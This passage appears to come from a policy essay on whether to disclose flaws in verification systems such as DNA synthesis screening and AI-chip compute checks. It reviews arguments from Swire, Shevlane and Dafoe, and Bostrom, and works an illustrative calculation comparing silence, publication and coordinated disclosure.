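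Most outside experts who commented on the finished paper approved of how the authors had handled it. David Relman of Stanford called the work laudable but said it left him wondering what people should do next. He compared it with an earlier study in which AI designed thousands of potential chemical weapons and the authors withheld the structures. That study was closer to a warning without a method. Drew Endy, also at Stanford, worried that attention to software flaws could distract from states' secret weapons programmes.

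Both objections to the disclosure remain reasonable. One is that other scientists cannot fully check the results without going through a gatekeeper that employs one of the authors. The other is that the paper tells everyone that the weakness exists and that some redesigned sequences still pass screening. The researchers used openly available AI tools, so a skilled team could probably do similar work without IBBIS's permission. The restrictions mainly hinder people with less skill, and hinder them less as AI models get better at technical work.

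### Why restricted access worked the second time

DNA synthesis companies could fix the flaw in their screening software because they wanted to catch dangerous orders, controlled the software, and could install the update without their customers' consent. Chip attestation has none of these advantages, since the party being checked owns the machine and the chipmakers refused to patch the 2025 attestation flaw. Location checks fall in between, because a regulator can require new software but needs the chip's owner to run it.

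The flu papers described a danger that governments could reduce over several years with better vaccines and surveillance, but no patch would have made the details safe to publish by a particular date. The board was therefore proposing to restrict the details indefinitely, while the countries most exposed to the virus wanted them immediately.

The number of people to tell also differed greatly. Microsoft could begin with a few companies and reach most of the large DNA makers through one consortium. These makers compete, but all of them lose if a customer uses their DNA to hurt people. In 2012, the people with a claim to the details worked for governments that did not fully trust one another, and some of those governments already suspected rich countries of taking their viruses and keeping the benefits.

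Time may have mattered as much as the institution. American officials had about three months in 2012 to invent a system for sharing the details, with the world's press watching. Microsoft's team had money and took more than a year, and the delay left few orders exposed because the screening tools already had patches. Alexanian and Wittmann both hope the next team will be faster now that it has an example to follow. A team that found a flaw with no fix would find it much harder to spend 18 months working out how to share the details.

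Others are trying to make such systems routine. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose that developers of biological AI restrict access to their tools according to risk and keep some oversight of their use. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that academic laboratories are unlikely to adopt this, because vetting users costs money and earns a scientist little credit. Microsoft's endowment covers the cost of vetting for one set of data.

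The vetting would need the most change before a verifier could copy it. IBBIS looks for a recognisable institution and a legitimate purpose, which is a sensible way to exclude a lone criminal or an applicant with a false identity. But a government trying to evade a treaty could pass these checks by sending a well-qualified scientist from a real university with a real research project.

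## Working out whether disclosure helps: three arguments and a calculation

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues decided which DNA screening data to withhold by asking how much each item would help an attacker. Someone who finds a failure in compute verification also has to ask how much each detail would help defenders, because information that helps one side usually helps the other.

### When secrecy works

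Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, started from two slogans. Computer-security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each is right in some circumstances. He sorted those circumstances by how much disclosure helps each side:

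| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An earlier draft of Swire's paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but it is much less useful against the tenth, who has seen it or heard about it. Secrecy therefore works best when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each one, and they cannot easily share what they learn. Secrecy also does less harm when outsiders could do little to improve the defence.

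A military base meets most of these conditions, because each attack on it takes substantial resources and the commander knows who his soldiers are and can order them to fix a weak point. Popular software meets almost none of them. Hackers can test a program thousands of times with little effort and share the results, and its maker cannot warn millions of users without the hackers hearing too.

Compute verification has features of both. On-site inspections are rare, so a smuggler learns little from them, but timed location checks run so often that he can learn from repeated attempts. Swire suggested that defenders could move their pits at random, so that every attack is like a first attack. Verifiers do much the same when they wait until the prover has committed to a record before choosing which jobs to re-run.

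Swire made an exception for surveillance methods, which he thought could often stay secret even where other defences should be open. He reasoned that an intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing. The trackers in chip shipments fit this exception fairly well, although resellers who open a server and find a tracker do learn from it.

Swire posted his paper to Full Disclosure, a security mailing list. In a reply, *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) objected that Swire used "attack" for both studying your own copy of a program, which you can do as often as you like, and breaking into somebody else's computer. Swire answered that attackers do not always have a copy to study. In compute verification, evaders often do because they own the chips, so a verifier that counts only the attempts it sees will overestimate how much secrecy helps.

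Barry Fitzgerald, another subscriber, thought the open-source and military cases were not really opposites, because open-source advocates want access to programs that people already have, while armies keep secrets about equipment that outsiders do not have. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire called the criticism "really thoughtful" and promised to consider it. Fitzgerald's distinction is useful here because the verifier keeps its inspection plans in its own office, but its monitoring equipment may sit in the prover's building.

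The security specialist Adam Shostack argued in Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that they make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make.

Outsiders can also help more than one might expect. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) concludes that a government should often release information that terrorists might use if the rest of society can make better use of it than terrorists can. In one of the paper's examples, two researchers found a weakness in the system for stopping known terrorists at the US border, and a change that would improve the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. They could not have found either without published data on fingerprint readers, and the government was adopting a version of the change.

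Shapiro and Siegel add that keeping quiet about a flaw can remove the pressure to repair it, since a company rarely pays the full cost of an attack on its own plant. Public reports about weak security at American nuclear power stations helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. In verification, the public may need to put pressure on the regulator, which has to pay for more inspections.

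### When a fix is hard

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but held back the largest version because it feared misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious users could build such a model anyway and that researchers needed access to develop defences. Two master's students at Brown University made their own version to show that the delay was futile.

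Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments suit software better than AI. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to change. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detection software helps only if someone can afford to run it everywhere, and attackers can train their systems to get past it.

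Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count the other benefits of open science, so a paper could harm security on balance and still be worth publishing.

A flaw in a chip check is more like a flaw in a lock, which they also use as a comparison, than like a social habit. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. He said there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Anyone who publishes an unfixable flaw in chips that are already in data centres can expect the same complaint.

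Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who gains from publication. An expert state laboratory may find a flaw unaided, and an amateur may be unable to use it even with instructions. The people who gain most are those in between, who can apply the finding but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For a chip check, it might include a reseller with one good engineer. Publishing working designs or code extends the zone to less skilled people, while a general account keeps it narrower.

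Shevlane and Dafoe think each researcher should ask what decision the whole field should make about publishing. They reject the excuse researchers sometimes give, that another group will soon publish the same result, because every group could say this. Whether evaders could discover the flaw themselves is still relevant.

The strongest reply, at least for verification, is one of their own factors, that a solution is easier to spread if one body can impose it. A single regulator can order more inspections, whereas millions of people would have to change how they answer the telephone. The regulator may therefore be able to compensate for a flaw that nobody can fix in the chip, provided it hears about the flaw and has the staff.

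### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types he describes correspond to choices that a finder has to make.

Full disclosure creates a data hazard because it gives evaders the details. A warning that omits the method avoids this but can still create an idea hazard, since a capable evader who knows that an attack is possible can work out how to do it. Even a review of published weaknesses can create an attention hazard by showing evaders which ones are worth their time.

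Other hazards come from what people believe about one another. A norm hazard arises when information upsets expectations that keep people honest. If a state obeys a treaty because it thinks its rivals do too, it might decide to cheat when it learns that the check is broken, even if no rival has cheated. A recognition hazard arises when people who privately know something have to admit it. Two governments might both know that a check is weak and keep to the treaty anyway, until a newspaper report forces them to defend the check in public.

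Bostrom catalogues these harms without weighing them against the benefits, so his paper does not show that a finder should stay silent. He says the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, because an evader who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may decide it is valuable. When partial information causes the danger, releasing more may be the remedy. The NSA's warning of 2 December 2026, issued after AI companies privately reported weaknesses in encryption, seems to be an example, because a little more detail would have prevented much of the confusion.

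He also quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that people inside secret organisations gain power and status from what they know, and so tend to see publication as a threat. A finder should remember this when an agency asks for silence about a flaw in its own check, because the agency may be right to ask but would also be embarrassed by publication.

### A calculation with invented numbers

These arguments identify what matters but not how much. A simple model can help with that, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

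Suppose *N* evaders would all gain equally from a flaw, and a share *k* of them already know about it. If the finder tells nobody, the flaw lasts for *Q* months, until a routine upgrade happens to remove it. If the finder publishes, public pressure shortens this to *P* months, but all the evaders can use the flaw in the meantime. One evader who can use the flaw for one month counts as one evader-month of exposure. The totals are

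silence: *k* × *N* × *Q*

publication: *N* × *P*

Publication therefore leads to less exposure when

*k* > *P*/*Q*.

The number of evaders cancels out, so the answer depends on how the share of them who already know about the failure compares with how much publication speeds up the repair. Rescorla's inequality leaves out the effect on repair speed because he assumed that the fix came out at the same time as the disclosure.

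Suppose three of ten evaders know about the flaw, which would last 24 months under silence and nine under publication. Silence results in 3 × 24 = 72 evader-months, and publication in 10 × 9 = 90. Silence is better because the share of evaders who already know, 30 per cent, is below the break-even share of 9/24, or 37.5 per cent.

Now suppose the finder tells the maker in confidence. With less pressure, the maker takes 12 months to release a repair, and the three evaders use the flaw during that time, which contributes 3 × 12 = 36. The details then come out, and a fifth of sites remain unrepaired for another six months. That adds 10 × 1/5 × 6 = 12, for a total of 48.

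| Evader-months of exposure | 30 per cent already know | 60 per cent already know |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 72 | 144 |
| Full publication | 90 | 90 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 48 | 84 |

If six evaders know instead of three, silence becomes by far the worst choice, and coordinated disclosure is only slightly better than publication. With these repair times, silence is best if fewer than 10 per cent of evaders know, coordinated disclosure is best if between 10 and 65 per cent do, and publication is best if more than 65 per cent do. A finder who can say only that the share is probably between 20 and 50 per cent can therefore still choose coordinated disclosure.

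A warning that leaves out the method could reduce exposure further. If it led to a repair in nine months and nobody else worked out the flaw, the exposure would be 3 × 9 = 27. If two more evaders worked out the flaw immediately, exposure would still be below the 48 of coordinated disclosure, but a third would push it above. However, Johnston found that general warnings about seals rarely led to repairs. If the verifier ignores the warning, the flaw lasts 24 months and the exposure is at least as high as under silence.

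### What the model leaves out

The calculation includes only people who are already trying to cheat. But a broken check still deters people who believe it works, until its failure is published. If the news tempts five more people to cheat, the total for publication is 15 × 9 = 135 instead of 90, while the total for coordinated disclosure rises only from 48 to 54. The verifier can counter this by announcing extra inspections. If these raise the chance of being caught enough to deter half of the original ten, the total for publication is 45, lower than any option in the table.

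Silence can do further harm because a verifier who trusts a broken check may cancel inspections that would have caught the same evaders. Suppose each evader-month does 50% more harm while the verifier does not know about the flaw. When three evaders know, the harm from silence is then equivalent to 108 evader-months, which makes publication better than silence. Coordinated disclosure avoids this extra harm only if the finder tells the verifier as well as the maker. If the finder tells only the maker, the harm under coordinated disclosure rises from 48 to 66.

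The answer changes most when nobody can repair the hardware. Suppose the flawed chips will stay in use for 48 months whatever the finder does. *P* then equals *Q*, and publication cannot lead to less exposure than silence, however many evaders already know of the flaw. If three know, the exposure is 144 under silence and 480 under publication. A year's embargo reduces the 480 only to 396, because everyone can use the flaw for the remaining three years. Telling only the verifier would be far better, if the verifier can compensate with inspections. If it needs six months to arrange them, the exposure is 3 × 6 = 18. This depends on the verifier acting without public pressure, which it may not do.

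The fifth of sites left unrepaired is also unlikely to be random, because evaders have a reason to delay the repair. If all ten evaders delay, the last six months of coordinated disclosure add 60 to the total instead of 12. The total rises to 96, which is higher than the total for either silence or full publication. The comparison is slightly unfair, since reluctant owners would probably also slow the repair after full publication. A verifier that can make the repair compulsory avoids much of the problem.

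An embargo can leak. If all ten evaders learn of the flaw after four months and the repair still takes 12 months, the harm under coordinated disclosure rises from 48 to 104. Coordinated disclosure is still better on average than silence unless the chance of such a leak exceeds about 43 per cent, and better than immediate publication unless it exceeds 75 per cent. The more people the finder has to tell, the less safe it is to assume that a leak is unlikely.

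Evaders may also discover the flaw during a long silence. If the share who know rises steadily from 30 to 60 per cent over the 24 months, the harm from silence is 108 instead of 72. The harm from coordinated disclosure is only 57, because it ends sooner. Nobody has measured rediscovery rates for verification hardware, so the assumed rise is one of the weakest numbers in the calculation.

Finally, some evaders can do much more harm than others. Suppose one of the ten is a state whose secret training programme would do as much harm as 20 smugglers, and again three of the ten know about the flaw. If the state is one of the three, the harm from silence is (20 + 2) × 24 = 528 smuggler-months. If all three are smugglers, it is 72. The harm from publication is (20 + 9) × 9 = 261 in both cases, so publication is much better than silence if the state already knows about the flaw and much worse if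 it doesn't.

The Goldilocks argument suggests that the state is more likely than the smugglers to know about the flaw already, which favours publication when the state is the main worry. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable opponent, and in export control the smugglers together may do most of the damage. A finder would need to ask the verifier which opponent the check is mainly meant to stop, and ask an intelligence agency whether that opponent seems to know about the flaw.
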